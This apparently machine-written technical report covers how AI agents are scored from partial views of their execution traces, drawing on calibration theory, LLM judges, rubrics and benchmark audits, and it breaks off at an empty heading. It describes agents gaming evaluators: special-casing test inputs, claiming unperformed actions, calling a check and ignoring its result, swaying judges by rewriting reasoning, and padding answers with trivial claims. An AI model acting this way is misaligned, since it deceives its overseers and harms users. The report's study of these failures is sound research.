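# Surrogate loss functions on the observable parts of an AI agent's execution trace

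## The trace, the visible part and the goal that cannot be measured

An AI agent is a language model together with software that lets it act. The model reads a task, calls tools such as a search engine or a command line, reads the results and continues until it gives an answer. Each run leaves a record called the execution trace. The full trace contains the inputs, the model's reasoning text, its tool calls and their results, the changes to the environment and the final answer. Anyone who wants to train an agent, or choose between two versions of it, has to turn traces into numbers. Most people score only part of the trace, such as the final answer or the output of a test suite.

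Once developers adjust the agent to raise the score, the score replaces what they wanted from the agent as the goal. Machine learning researchers have long called this kind of substitute a surrogate loss. Learners minimise losses by convention, so a surrogate loss is a surrogate score with its sign reversed. For classification, where surrogate losses were first used, statisticians have proved under which conditions minimising the surrogate also minimises the real loss. Developers of agents also use surrogates, but mostly without such a proof.

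In this report, the surrogate is the reward, which stands in for a goal that cannot be measured. In reinforcement learning, "surrogate objective" can also mean a formula that makes each model update manageable while the reward stays fixed, as in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

### The loop of run, score and update

Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript of a run from its outcome. The transcript is the complete record of outputs, tool calls, reasoning and intermediate results, and the outcome is the state of the environment at the end. For example, a flight-booking agent may say it has booked a flight when the airline's database holds no reservation. The execution trace as defined above covers both transcript and outcome. OpenAI's developer documentation page *Trace grading* uses "trace" more narrowly,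 for the log of decisions, tool calls and reasoning steps. The wider definition is safer because a complete log can still omit a side effect that does not appear in any tool result.

The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions. The policy is determined by the model's weights, the prompt, the tools and the surrounding code, so a developer can change it without changing the weights. For the same reason, Anthropic treats an evaluation of "an agent" as an evaluation of the model and software working together.

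Improvement happens in a loop. The agent runs on a set of tasks, usually several times each, because its output varies between attempts. An evaluator (a test suite, a person or another model) scores the visible part of each trace. To make high-scoring behaviour more frequent, a training algorithm then updates the policy by changing the weights, or a person or program updates it by rewriting the prompt or keeping the best of several versions.

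*VeRO* (2026) formalises the case where an AI agent does the updating. A coding agent, the optimiser, repeatedly modifies a target agent. After each round it receives the input, the target agent's output and the score for each training example. Its practical aim is "lift", the gain in average score over a baseline version. How much of the trace the optimiser can read is a design choice. So parts of the trace can be hidden both from the evaluator that forms the score and from the optimiser that decides what to change.

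The loop has effects even when nothing in it resembles cheating. Anthropic describes an example from web search in Claude.ai. A team that tests only whether the agent searches when it should may get an agent that searches for almost everything, because needless searches don't lower its score. Anthropic's team had to add questions that the model should answer from memory, such as who founded Apple, and still needed many rounds of revision to balance the two behaviors.

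### Notation

In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) model a run as a sequence of states and actions, which an ideal evaluator would assess in full. They note that real evaluators may lack the time and capacity to do this, and judge from a partial observation.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| π | the policy |
| τ | the execution trace of one run |
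| R(τ) | the true worth of that run to the designers |
| J(π) = E[R(τ)] | the average true worth over the traces that π produces |
| O(τ) | the part or summary of the trace that the evaluator sees; the rule O is the projection |
| R_obs(O(τ)) | the score computed from the visible part |
| J_obs(π) = E[R_obs(O(τ))] | the average score over the traces that π produces |
| Δ(π) = J_obs(π) − J(π) | the evaluation error: how much better the policy looks than it is |

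E stands for the expected value, or long-run average. Developers can estimate J_obs by running the agent many times and averaging the scores. They cannot estimate J this way because nobody has recorded R(τ) for each trace. R and J make up the latent objective.

Two different obstacles can keep an objective latent. In Li and colleagues' account, the obstacle is time, because the full trace would settle the matter if someone could study it for long enough. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) starts from a harder obstacle, which is that the true reward is too complex to codify exactly. The paper treats the true reward as unknown and has the agent optimise a proxy. It also assumes that the proxy is statistically independent of the environment given the true reward. This means that the proxy reflects some knowledge of what its designer wanted, but no further knowledge of the world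 in which the agent would act. Reading more of the trace helps when the obstacle is time, but it helps much less when the designer could not say how bad a given side effect was even with the whole trace available.

The same paper restricts reward to outcomes, so how the agent reached an outcome does not affect the outcome's value. Here R is a function of the whole trace, so it can be lower for a run that reached the right answer by reading somebody's private mail.

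### Surrogate losses in ordinary machine learning

Take a program that sorts emails into spam (y = +1) and other mail (y = −1). For each email x it computes a number f(x) and predicts its sign. The product α = y·f(x), the margin, is positive when the prediction is right. Zero-one loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct prediction, and its average over a sample of n labelled emails is the share of mistakes:

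(1/n) Σ 1[yᵢ f(xᵢ) ≤ 0]

This is the quantity that the user of a spam filter cares about, and it is a very awkward one to minimise. Plotted against the margin, zero-one loss is a step. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025) restates the difficulty: the derivative of a step is zero wherever it exists, so a method that improves f by following the slope has no slope to follow. For many useful classes of functions the direct minimisation is computationally intractable, as Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006), in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*, point out. Practitioners therefore minimise a convex (bowl-shaped) function φ of the margin instead. Two common choices are

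hinge loss: φ(α) = max(1 − α, 0)

logistic loss: φ(α) = log(1 + e^(−α))

At margins of 2, 0.5 and −1, hinge loss is 0, 0.5 and 2, while zero-one loss is 0, 0 and 1. Hinge loss falls steadily as a wrong prediction moves towards a right one, so the learner has a direction in which to improve.

It remains to show that a learner who minimises φ also ends up with few mistakes. Bartlett and colleagues reduce this to a single input. Suppose that emails of one exact description are spam with probability η. If the program assigns them the number α, its average surrogate loss on them is

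C(α) = η φ(α) + (1 − η) φ(−α)

The best prediction is spam if η is above one half and other mail if it is below. Bartlett and colleagues call φ classification-calibrated if, for every η other than one half, the lowest C the program can reach with an α that lacks the correct sign is strictly higher than the lowest C it can reach at all. Hinge loss meets this condition. For example, with η = 0.7, C(α) equals 1 − 0.4α between −1 and 1 and reaches its minimum of 0.6 at α = 1, while C is at least 1 for every α of zero or below. *Unifying Lower Bounds on Prediction Dimension of Consistent Convex Surrogates* (2021) explains the idea informally by saying that one cannot reach the optimal surrogate loss while making a suboptimal prediction.

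From this condition on single inputs follows a guarantee for the whole problem. Write L(f) for the expected zero-one loss, L_φ(f) for the expected surrogate loss, and L* and L_φ* for the lowest values that any function could achieve. Then

ψ(L(f) − L*) ≤ L_φ(f) − L_φ*

where ψ is a function that depends only on φ. If φ is calibrated, driving the right-hand side to zero forces the excess of mistakes to zero too, whatever the distribution of the data. If φ is not calibrated, there are distributions on which this fails. The inequality also gives a rate of exchange. For hinge loss ψ(θ) = θ, so a learner within 0.02 of the best possible surrogate loss is within 0.02 of the best possible error rate. For exponential loss, φ(α) = e^(−α), ψ(θ) = 1 − √(1 − θ²), and the same 0.02 only guarantees an error rate within about 0.2 of the best.

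Bartlett and colleagues show that a convex φ is calibrated exactly when it has a negative derivative at zero. A loss can be convex and always decreasing, as a sensible loss should be, and still fail this condition. Their example equals e^(−2α) up to zero and e^(−α) beyond it, so it has a kink at zero and no derivative there. With η = 0.4, its average loss is lowest at exactly α = 0. A learner can approach that minimum from the positive side, predicting the less likely class at every step.

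Even for a calibrated loss, the guarantee covers only the error from replacing one loss with another, not the errors from a finite sample or too narrow a class of functions.

### What changes when the true objective is latent

Bartlett and colleagues could compare φ with zero-one loss because zero-one loss has a formula, even though it is hard to optimise. A practitioner who distrusts the theorem in a particular case can measure the true loss by counting mistakes on labelled emails.

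This holds beyond classification. *Surrogate Objectives for Batch Policy Optimization in One-step Decision Making* (Chen, Gummadi and colleagues, 2019) studies policies that choose a single action in each situation. It shows that expected reward, as an objective, can have suboptimal plateaus and exponentially many local optima, and it constructs a convex surrogate that is calibrated with respect to a smoothed version of expected reward. It extends the method to data that record the true reward, but only for some of the actions. *Optimizing Black-box Metrics with Adaptive Surrogates* (Jiang, Adigun and colleagues, 2020) addresses metrics whose formula is unknown but whose value can still be obtained on request. It models such a metric as a monotonic function of a few easier losses, uses evaluations of the metric to estimate how it responds to each loss, and proves convergence under smoothness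 assumptions.

A latent objective returns no values during optimisation, and the visible part of the trace may also omit information needed to judge it. Suppose two traces have the same visible part but different worth, so that O(τ₁) = O(τ₂) while R(τ₁) > R(τ₂). R_obs then gives them the same score whatever formula the developers choose, because no formula can recover what O has discarded. A better-shaped φ fixed the spam filter because all the information was there and only the slope was missing.

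Reading traces is the closest equivalent to counting mistakes on labelled emails. Anthropic advises teams to read the transcripts and grades from many trials, saying they will not otherwise know whether their graders work, but concedes that this takes a lot of time and does not scale.

Theorists have proved some conditional guarantees for proxies of this sort. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) bounds the regret of a model trained on a corrected surrogate, meaning its shortfall against the model that optimising the true objective would have produced. The proof assumes that the surrogate is close to the true objective and that the corrected version stays close to the surrogate, and the correction uses ground-truth labels for selected outputs. A developer whose objective is latent cannot take the surrogate's closeness to it for granted. According to *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026),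 earlier theory has identified transformations of a reward that preserve the order of policies, so an optimiser can use the transformed reward without harm, but theoretical understanding of what makes a good proxy is still limited. The developer would need to know R to verify that R_obs is a harmless transformation of it.

### Three traces of a coding agent

This example and its numbers are invented. A user asks a coding agent to fix a bug in a repository that has five visible tests. The agent's policy can produce three traces.

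- Trace A is a real fix that passes four of the five tests. Its true worth is 0.9.
- Trace B recognises the inputs that the tests use and returns the expected answers for those inputs. It passes all five tests and is worth 0.1.
- Trace C is a real fix that passes all five tests, but along the way the agent deletes a file of the user's outside the repository. It is worth 0.3.

Three evaluators score these traces. The first sees only the test results and gives a score equal to the share of tests passed. The second also sees the code changes and gives the same score, except that code that special-cases the test inputs gets 0.1. The third sees the full log, which in this example records the deletion, and scores the whole trace as the user would.

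| What the evaluator sees | A | B | C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test results | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 | B and C tie, then A |
| Test results and code changes | 0.8 | 0.1 | 1.0 | C, A, B |
| Full log | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.3 | A, C, B |

A ranking based only on test results puts the best trace last. Adding the code changes exposes B, but the ranking is still wrong at the top, which matters most for an optimiser. C alone now ranks first, because the deletion took place outside the repository and no record of code changes would contain it. An evaluator could plausibly have this limited view, since Anthropic reports that coding evaluations in practice typically combine unit tests with a language model's assessment of code quality.

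An evaluator that reads the full log and judges it well will rank A first. The log shows that a file disappeared, but it may not show how much the file mattered to the user, which determines whether the run is worth 0.3 or 0.7.

Suppose the policy starts by producing A in 60% of runs and B and C in 20% each. Its true average, J, is 0.62, but the average computed from test results, J_obs, is 0.88, an evaluation error of 0.26. If updates based on J_obs shift the policy to 10% A and 45% each of B and C, J_obs rises to 0.98 while J falls to 0.27.

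Before the first update, the evaluator who also sees the code changes seems much more reliable. It gives the same initial policy an average of 0.70, an error of only 0.08. But the policy that maximises its score produces C every time, so J_obs is 1.0 while J is 0.3, and the error grows to 0.7.

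## What the evaluator is shown

An evaluator of AI agents may read a single sentence or a log of a hundred thousand characters. Five projections are common:

| Projection | What it keeps | What it drops | Cost of reading | Who writes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer | The agent's message to the user | Everything the agent did, and whether the message is true | Lowest | The agent |
| End state of the environment | The results of the run in the places that the evaluator checks | Skipped steps, changes elsewhere, what the agent told the user | Almost nothing per run, but experts must first write the check | The environment, in response to the agent |
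| Tool calls and results | Actions, their arguments and the responses | The agent's reasons, and side effects that no result mentions | High, and rising with the length of the run | The agent writes the calls, the tools write the results |
| Reasoning text | The reasons and plans that the agent states | Any influence on its choices that it does not write down | High | The agent |
| Summary or rubric-based extract | Whatever the summariser selects | Anything that has no place in the summary | One full reading by the summariser, then low | Another model, partly from the agent's own text |

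Showing the evaluator only the request and the final reply saves time. In *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026), the same language model took 3.5 seconds per customer-service run to judge the request and reply, and 10.4 seconds to check every step. But an agent that only claims to have done the work can send the same reply as one that did it.

A check of the end state does not rely on the agent's own report of what it did. In τ²-bench, a benchmark for conversational agents, the check covers the final database state and the agent's final communication. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined 58 runs of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a perfect score on this check and found at least one procedural violation, such as a missing confirmation, in 48 of them. In *BABA-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that act as advocates for patients, agents reached all required outcomes in 921 of 1,974 runs but broke a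 procedural rule in 254 of those 921, most often by acting without a necessary permission. The model that completed the most cases was not the one that followed procedure best. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) points out that a database check can also pass a run in which the agent misinformed the user.

End-state checks can also reject runs that succeeded. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad et al., 2025) compared benchmarks' own rule-based checks with expert labels on 1,302 runs of web agents. When a check reported success, the experts agreed 83.8% of the time, but the checks recognised only 55.9% of the runs that the experts considered successful. For example, a rule written for one listing on a shopping site will reject an agent that finds another valid one.

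Tool calls and their results show how the agent did the task, but they give the evaluator much more to read. *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces* (Johnson and Helm, 2026) gives an example in which an agent changes one pattern in two places in a file, and the trace is 98,806 characters long.

The usefulness of such a log depends on which fields it contains and what the evaluator wants to know. In *TelemetrySuffBench*, Zhu and Pu (2026) planted a wrong reference early in a workflow so that a later step updated the wrong record. They then gave five language models different versions of the log. With the full log, the models detected nearly every failure and identified the step where it began in 33.8% to 97.2% of cases, depending on the model. When the log omitted tool results but kept tool names, arguments and statuses, they still detected nearly every failure but identified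 its origin in at most 0.5% of cases. A developer with that log could penalise the run as a whole but wouldn't know which decision caused the failure.

Reasoning text may hold the missing explanation, but the agent can write anything there. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) found that rewriting an agent's reasoning can sway a judge even when the actions and observations stay the same. Judges also struggle to notice missing steps. When *C2-Faith* (2026) deleted steps from verified reasoning, judges systematically overestimated how complete the remainder was.

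### The equal-projection limit

Two traces with the same projection must get the same score, whatever the scoring rule. If the evaluator is a language model that samples its verdicts, individual verdicts may differ, but each verdict has the same probability for both traces. Using a more capable model does not remove this limit, but letting the judge query the database itself does, because it then sees more than the original projection.

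Suppose a support agent always sends the same reply after a refund. In 80% of runs it first checked that the customer was eligible, and those runs are worth 1. In the other 20% it skipped the check, and those runs are worth 0. An evaluator who sees only the reply has to give every run the same score. The score with the lowest mean squared error is 0.8, the average worth of the runs, which gives an error of 0.16.

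Evaluators sometimes name the origin of a fault even when the visible trace is not enough to determine it. Zhu and Pu built pairs of faulty traces that looked identical to the models, byte for byte, although the faults began at different steps. The instructions told the models to report insufficient evidence in such cases. When the visible log was sparse, no model named an origin. When it was detailed but still identical within each pair, Claude Opus 5 named one in 12.5% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.4%, GPT-5.5 in 87.5%, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max in all of them. A stricter prompt, which asked the models to rule out other origins before naming one, lowered GPT-5.5's rate to 38.9% but did not change the behaviour of DeepSeek-V4-Pro or Qwen 3.7 Max.

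### What a judge of final replies misses

Mohammadi's study measures how misleading a judge's apparent success can be under this limit. Its setting is a simulated support desk for refunds with seven tools and a written procedure. A script carries out each task correctly, and a program then makes a single edit to the run to create a fault. The test set has 100 clean runs and 300 faulty ones, 50 for each of six types of fault:

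- The agent looks up the order again when it should read the refund policy.
- It requests the policy for an invented product.
- It issues a refund without checking eligibility.
- It refunds an amount that the check did not authorise.
- It stops before finishing and sends a holding message.
- It adds an invented promise to the reply.

The first four leave the final reply unchanged from the clean run. Because every faulty run has a clean original, Mohammadi can subtract the rate at which a judge flags the originals from the rate at which it flags the faulty versions. This difference, the paired discrimination, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that cannot tell the two apart.

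The main comparison uses one model, Qwen 2.5 with 14 billion parameters. As a reply judge, it received the request and the reply. As a step judge, it received the whole run and instructions to check each step.

| Measure | Reply judge | Step judge |
|---|---|---|
| Clean runs flagged | 33% | 0% |
| Faulty runs flagged, when the reply is unchanged | 34% to 76%, by type | 100% |
| Paired discrimination, reply unchanged | 0 | 1.00 |
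| Paired discrimination, early stop | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| Paired discrimination, invented promise | 0.16 | 0.18 |

The reply judge flagged up to three quarters of unauthorised refunds, but it also flagged 13 of the 17 clean full-price refunds, so testing it only on faulty runs could mislead a developer. When Mohammadi repeated the test on a newer version of the software that runs the model, the judge's detection rates on these four types fell to between 20% and 26%, and its discrimination stayed at zero. If one run in twenty were faulty, only about 9% of the judge's flags would point to a real fault.

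The step judge saw more and also had different instructions, so Mohammadi tested the other combinations too. When the model saw only the reply, it could not detect faults that left the reply unchanged, whatever its instructions. When it saw every step but was told to judge only the reply, its discrimination on those faults was 0.69. Seeing the steps was necessary, and the instruction to check them accounted for the rest of the step judge's advantage.

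The step judge did not reliably check the reply against the evidence. It caught an invented voucher all eight times, but caught the other three invented promises only once in 42 runs. In one case the agent claimed in its reply to have cancelled a subscription that appeared nowhere in the log. The judge found all six steps correct and passed the run with a confidence of 0.92.

These faults are artificial, and the advantage of the fuller view was less clear on mistakes a model made on its own. Mohammadi had the same Qwen model handle 60 requests. A rule-based check found 13 faulty runs, all of which ended too early. The reply judge flagged 11 of them and the step judge only 6. But the reply judge also flagged 18 of the 47 runs that had passed the check, against 4 for the step judge, so it probably raised many more false alarms. The rule-based check can't detect every type of fault, so some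 of those 47 runs may have been faulty too.

### When more detail helps

Call a projection O₂ finer than O₁ if O₁(τ) can be worked out from O₂(τ), as the final reply can be read off a full log. For a fixed distribution of traces, the best prediction of the true worth under squared error is its average among traces that look the same, E[R | O]. The finer view satisfies

E[(R − E[R | O₂])²] ≤ E[(R − E[R | O₁])²]

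An evaluator with the finer view can ignore the extra detail and make the same prediction as before, so its best prediction cannot be worse. In the refund example, showing the evaluator the tool calls as well as the reply reduces the error from 0.16 to zero.

The inequality applies to the best possible evaluator, and real evaluators can do worse when they are shown more. When Lù and colleagues gave a GPT-4o mini judge only a screenshot of the final web page, 64.5% of the runs it called successful were successful. Adding the page's accessibility tree, a text description of its elements, lowered this to 62.1%. In Zhu and Pu's study, four of the five models found where a fault began at least as well after tool inputs and state changes were removed from the log. Zhu and Pu suggest that extra detail about later events can distract a model from the origin.

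Optimisation causes a different problem, because the average E[R | O] depends on the policy that produced the traces. Suppose the refund evaluator now sees which tools the agent called, but not their results. In the original runs, the agent refunded money after an eligibility check only if the check approved it. The evaluator therefore learns to give 1 to runs with a check and 0 to runs without one, which is exactly right for those traces. If developers then train the agent on this score, it can get 1 for every unauthorised refund by calling the check and ignoring the result. The evaluator that saw only the reply would have given those runs 0.8, so the evaluator that sees more of the trace now overrates them by more.

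Showing the evaluator the results of the check would expose this particular trick, but it would also give the agent another visible field to satisfy. How easily the agent can satisfy that field depends partly on who writes it. An agent can simply add a reassuring sentence to its reasoning, but to get a real approval from the eligibility tool it has to find an eligible customer or tamper with the tool.

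### Scoring the route of a research agent

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, apply a fuller view to deep research agents, which search the web over many steps to answer a difficult question. Developers usually rank these agents by Pass@1, the share of questions they answer correctly on one attempt. *TRACE* instead gives each run a utility:

U(τ) = 1[answer correct] · Eff(τ)^a · Cog(τ)^b

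The first factor is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and a and b are weights. Efficiency compares the length of the run with the cost of its actions:

Eff(τ) = (1 + γ ln T) / (1 + ln Σ cₜpₜ)

T is the number of steps, γ sets a small bonus for longer tasks, and cₜ is the cost of step t. The penalty pₜ is normally 1, and grows when two steps in a row bring nothing new and return similar material. Cognitive quality, Cog, is a weighted average of grounding and robustness. Grounding is the geometric mean, over all claims in the answer, of the probability that the cited evidence supports the claim. Robustness falls as the agent needs more steps to recover from misleading information.

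Ranking agents by utility gives a different order from ranking them by correct answers. On a set of 500 tasks, DeepSeek-V3.1-671B had the highest Pass@1 of the open-source agents, 65.8%, but a utility of 0.65. AgentFounder-30B answered 60.1% correctly and had a utility of 0.81. Most of the difference in utility came from efficiency, where DeepSeek scored 0.68 and AgentFounder 0.88.

But AgentFounder's average utility is higher than its share of correct answers, even though the formula gives every wrong answer zero. Either its correct runs scored about 1.35 on average, or the reported averages leave out failed runs. The second is more likely, because the components average 0.88 and 0.91. In that case utility measures how well an agent works when it succeeds, and comparing overall performance requires multiplying it by Pass@1. AgentFounder still beats DeepSeek on that product, 0.49 to 0.43.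 Gemini-2.5-pro-DeepResearch has a higher utility than OpenAI Deep Research (0.88 against 0.85) but a lower Pass@1 (75.4% against 78.2%), so the two tie at 0.66.

A developer can learn more from the component scores than from Pass@1 about why an agent is slow or its answers are badly sourced. The scores do not establish that the new ranking is closer to what users want, since a formula that penalizes resource use will necessarily lower the rank of an agent that uses a lot of resources. The method also needs tasks with known answers, because it decides whether a step added anything new by comparing the material found with the correct answer. It therefore cannot score open research questions in the same way.

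Chen and colleagues suggest that developers could use the utility as a reward for training, but an agent might then learn to raise its grounding score by adding trivial claims. An answer with one claim that has a 0.25 probability of support gets a grounding score of 0.25. If the agent adds three trivial claims that each have a probability of 1, the geometric mean rises to 0.71, although the doubtful claim is no better supported. An evaluator who checked only whether the final answer was correct would give the agent no reason to add the trivial claims.

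### Raw traces, extracts and the identity of the system

A summary can be useful because it leaves things out. Johnson and Helm wanted to predict an agent's score on a whole benchmark from its traces on a few tasks, using earlier traces from other systems for comparison. They worked mainly with SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues from GitHub, and represented each trace in three ways. The raw version used text from the start and end of the trace. For the generic extract, a language model described the run under six fixed headings, such as how the agent found the relevant code and whether it tested its change. For the task-specific extract, the model first wrote a rubric for the issue, listing what to look for under each heading, then filled it in.

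Johnson and Helm used a text encoder to turn each version into a list of numbers, then trained probes, which are simple linear classifiers, to predict facts about a trace from these numbers. They used 2,129 traces from 107 systems on 20 tasks. They tested the correctness probe on model families left out of training, and the probes for the system and its parts on tasks left out of training. The table gives the results for one of seven encoders. Accuracy is averaged over the classes, so a probe that always predicts the most common class scores poorly. The harness is the software around the model.

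| What the probe predicts | Raw trace | Generic extract | Task-specific extract | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the result was correct | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| Which system produced the trace | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| Which model family it used | 0.97 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| Which harness it used | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.29 | 0.02 |

The extracts preserve the signal about correctness but remove much of the signal about which system produced the trace. Across all seven encoders, probes identified the system with an accuracy of 0.68 to 0.89 from raw traces and 0.11 to 0.21 from task-specific extracts, which is still well above chance.

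The extract's slightly higher accuracy on correctness is consistent with the rule about finer projections. An extract made from a trace cannot contain more information about the run than the trace and the task description together. But the raw version included only the beginning and end of each trace, and the probes were simple. A better evaluator given the whole trace might do at least as well.

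Identity is a source of bias because it helps an evaluator guess the result without looking at the work. The 107 systems solved between 10% and 79% of the benchmark's issues, so knowing which system wrote a patch helps predict whether the patch is correct. Suppose two systems submit equally convincing patches, and one system usually solves 80% of issues while the other solves 40%. An evaluator who relies on their records would give the patches 0.8 and 0.4. Those may be sensible guesses, but the difference between them has nothing to do with the runs under evaluation. The evaluation error Δ then varies from system to system, and comparing systems by J_obs partly compares their reputations. In training, an agent could gain by copying the phrasing and formatting of a stronger system. Language models that act as judges also tend to prefer their own output, which Mohammadi lists as a known flaw.

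The probes establish that identity is easy to recover from a raw trace, but they don't establish that any particular judge uses it. Johnson and Helm's predictions suggest that it makes scores harder to predict. When they excluded all systems from the same model family as the one being predicted, so that the predictor had no closely related systems to compare with, raw traces from 20 tasks gave an average error of 0.089 in the predicted benchmark score. Generic extracts reduced this to 0.068 and task-specific extracts to 0.060.

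The extracts also keep some facts about the process that the final patch would not show. In the example with the long trace, the issue concerned a username check that accepted a trailing line break. Two systems made the same correction. According to the extracts, one tested it only with its own script and left three new files behind, while the other ran 494 existing tests.

A model still has to read each trace to produce the extracts. Johnson and Helm used only DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They had planned to try other models, but one provider banned their account and accused them of trying to copy its model's reasoning. So it is unclear how much the results depend on the summariser. An extract can also hide where a statement came from. If an agent falsely writes that all tests passed and the summariser repeats it as fact, the evaluator sees the claim as the summariser's description of what happened.

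## How the visible part becomes a score

The projection determines what an evaluator can know about a run. Developers still need a rule, R_obs, that turns the visible part into a number. For agents, they mostly use programmatic checks, reward models fitted to people's preferences, LLM judges given a list of criteria, or separate scores for each step.

### Programmatic checks

A programmatic check compares the state the agent leaves behind, such as a changed repository, with fixed expectations and usually returns 1 or 0. In SWE-Gym, a collection of training tasks for coding agents, each task pairs a GitHub issue with the tests the original developers added when they resolved it. The agent sees the issue but not the tests. Its patch, or proposed code change, scores 1 if the tests for the bug now pass and all tests that previously passed still do, and 0 otherwise.

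Such collections accept a task if the reference fix passes the tests and the original code fails them. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* that this shows an agent can earn the reward, but correct patches can still fail the tests and incorrect ones can pass. They had Claude and GPT models judge the tests of 2,001 SWE-Gym tasks, and counted a test as faulty only if it rejected an alternative fix that the models had written and run. By this standard, 55% of the tasks had a test that rejects correct fixes. One issue asked for a deprecation warning without giving its wording, but the hidden test required the exact sentence the original developers had written.

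Tests also accept wrong patches. Of the 1,854 distinct patches that passed on tasks that survived the audit, 26.1% were wrong, and the two model families did not both confirm that another 37.3% were correct. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) describes a curve-fitting function that had to handle missing values. The test covered only data in which both variables had missing values, and a wrong patch passed it. *SWE-ABS* (2026) describes passing the developers' tests as necessary but not sufficient for a correct patch, but the SWE-Gym audit suggests that it is often not necessary.

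The audit's verdicts are imperfect. Two of the researchers checked a sample without knowing the models' verdicts. For 33 of 45 flagged tests, both agreed that neither the issue nor the repository settled what the test required. Of 15 patches the models had called wrong, one researcher agreed on 10 and the other on 12. A model trained on audited tasks still scored 2.4 and 2.7 percentage points higher on two benchmarks than one trained on the same number of original tasks of similar difficulty. Adding tests that caught a quarter of the wrong patches made no detectable difference, but the benchmarks' tests also accept wrong patches, which could have hidden an improvement.

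Agents that write their own tests face the same two errors. *SWEPatchTest* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures whether a test suite reproduces the bug, accepts correct patches and rejects incorrect ones.

### Reward models fitted to preferences

When no script can check the result, developers can ask people which of two outputs is better and fit a reward model to their choices. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each visible part a score r and assumes that the probability of preferring a to b depends only on the difference between their scores:

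P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(a) − r(b))))

For each comparison with winner w and loser l, the loss is

−log P(w preferred to l) = log(1 + e^(−(r(w) − r(l))))

This is the logistic loss from the spam filter, with the difference in scores in place of the margin. If the model scores the two outputs 2 and 1, it predicts that 73% of people will prefer the first. The loss is 0.31 if the rater prefers the first and 1.31 if the rater prefers the second. After fitting, the reward model takes a single visible part and returns r. Adding 5 to every score wouldn't change the predictions, so r can be used to rank two runs, but r alone doesn't show whether either was acceptable.

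The guarantee for calibrated losses applies here only to predicting the raters' choices. A high score means that people would often prefer the output, but the output may not be much better. Suppose two replies differ only in a polite closing sentence, and 95% of raters prefer the polite one. The fitted difference in score is log(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9. If two other replies differ in a subtle mistake that would waste a day of the user's work, and only 60% of raters prefer the correct one, the difference is about 0.4. An agent therefore gains about seven times as much from adding the polite sentence as from avoiding the mistake.

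### LLM judges with rubrics

A rubric is a list of criteria for one task. An LLM judge reads the task, the visible part and the rubric, and decides whether each criterion holds. A program then combines the verdicts. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use a weighted sum in which negative weights mark undesirable properties:

score = [Σ⁺ wₖgₖ + Σ⁻ |wₖ|(1 − gₖ)] / Σ |wₖ|

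Here gₖ is 1 if criterion k holds and 0 if not, Σ⁺ sums over the criteria with positive weights, and Σ⁻ sums over those with negative weights. Suppose a medical answer is graded on whether it gives the correct dose (weight 3), lists the side effects (weight 1) and invents a source (weight −2). An answer that does only the first scores (3 + 0 + 2)/6, or about 0.83, because it earns 2 points for not inventing a source. If it also invented a source, it would score 0.5.

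*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) tested rubric scores as training rewards in medicine and science, and left agents to later work. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) applied rubric scores to coding agents. One agent explores the repository and writes a rubric with weights from 1 to 3. A judge then scores each patch using only the issue, the rubric and the patch, because an agent's reasoning could bias the score. For each of 500 issues, the judge chose the best of 16 patches written by the same model. Its choices resolved 54.2% of the issues, compared with 39.6% when choosing at random and 65.6% when choosing with the hidden tests.

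Some patches passed the tests but scored below 0.7 on the rubric. On a sample of 100 issues, GPT-5 judged 54% of the failed criteria in such cases useful, often because the patch had missed the root cause. It judged the other 46% unhelpful, for instance because they required one specific fix. GPT-5 had also done the grading, so this is weak evidence that the rubric was right and the tests wrong.

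Judges make mistakes when they apply a rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues compared candidate judges with a panel of three stronger models. GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited 10.3% of all criteria in medicine and 19.8% in science, while GPT-OSS-120B wrongly credited 4.8% and 5.5%. The wrong credits fell into three groups of similar size: the judge accepted an answer that met only part of a compound criterion, inferred a statement the answer never made, or accepted a related topic in place of the specific claim.

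A judge that applies the rubric correctly can still reward worse answers. In the rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues analysed, criteria that reward an answer for containing something carried 90.2% of the weight. They trained a model on medical questions with the stronger judge, then asked the panel to compare it with the original model. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it didn't. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and much less concise. This effect may depend on the criteria. *Autorubric* (2026) reports that in a small training run with expert-written criteria, answers became a third shorter while the average rubric score on 81 validation prompts rose from 0.756 to 0.795.

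The weighted sum is itself a choice. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, treat the verdicts as evidence about a single underlying quality q. In the standard form of such a model, an answer meets criterion i with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−aᵢ(q − bᵢ)))

where bᵢ is the difficulty of the criterion and aᵢ is how sharply it separates good answers from bad ones. A criterion that good and bad answers meet equally often then contributes almost nothing, whatever importance its writer gave it. Training with this score raised the average share of criteria met by 1.7 points over a standard method. That measure also relies on rubrics, so it can't reveal faults that the rubrics omit.

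### Scores for single steps

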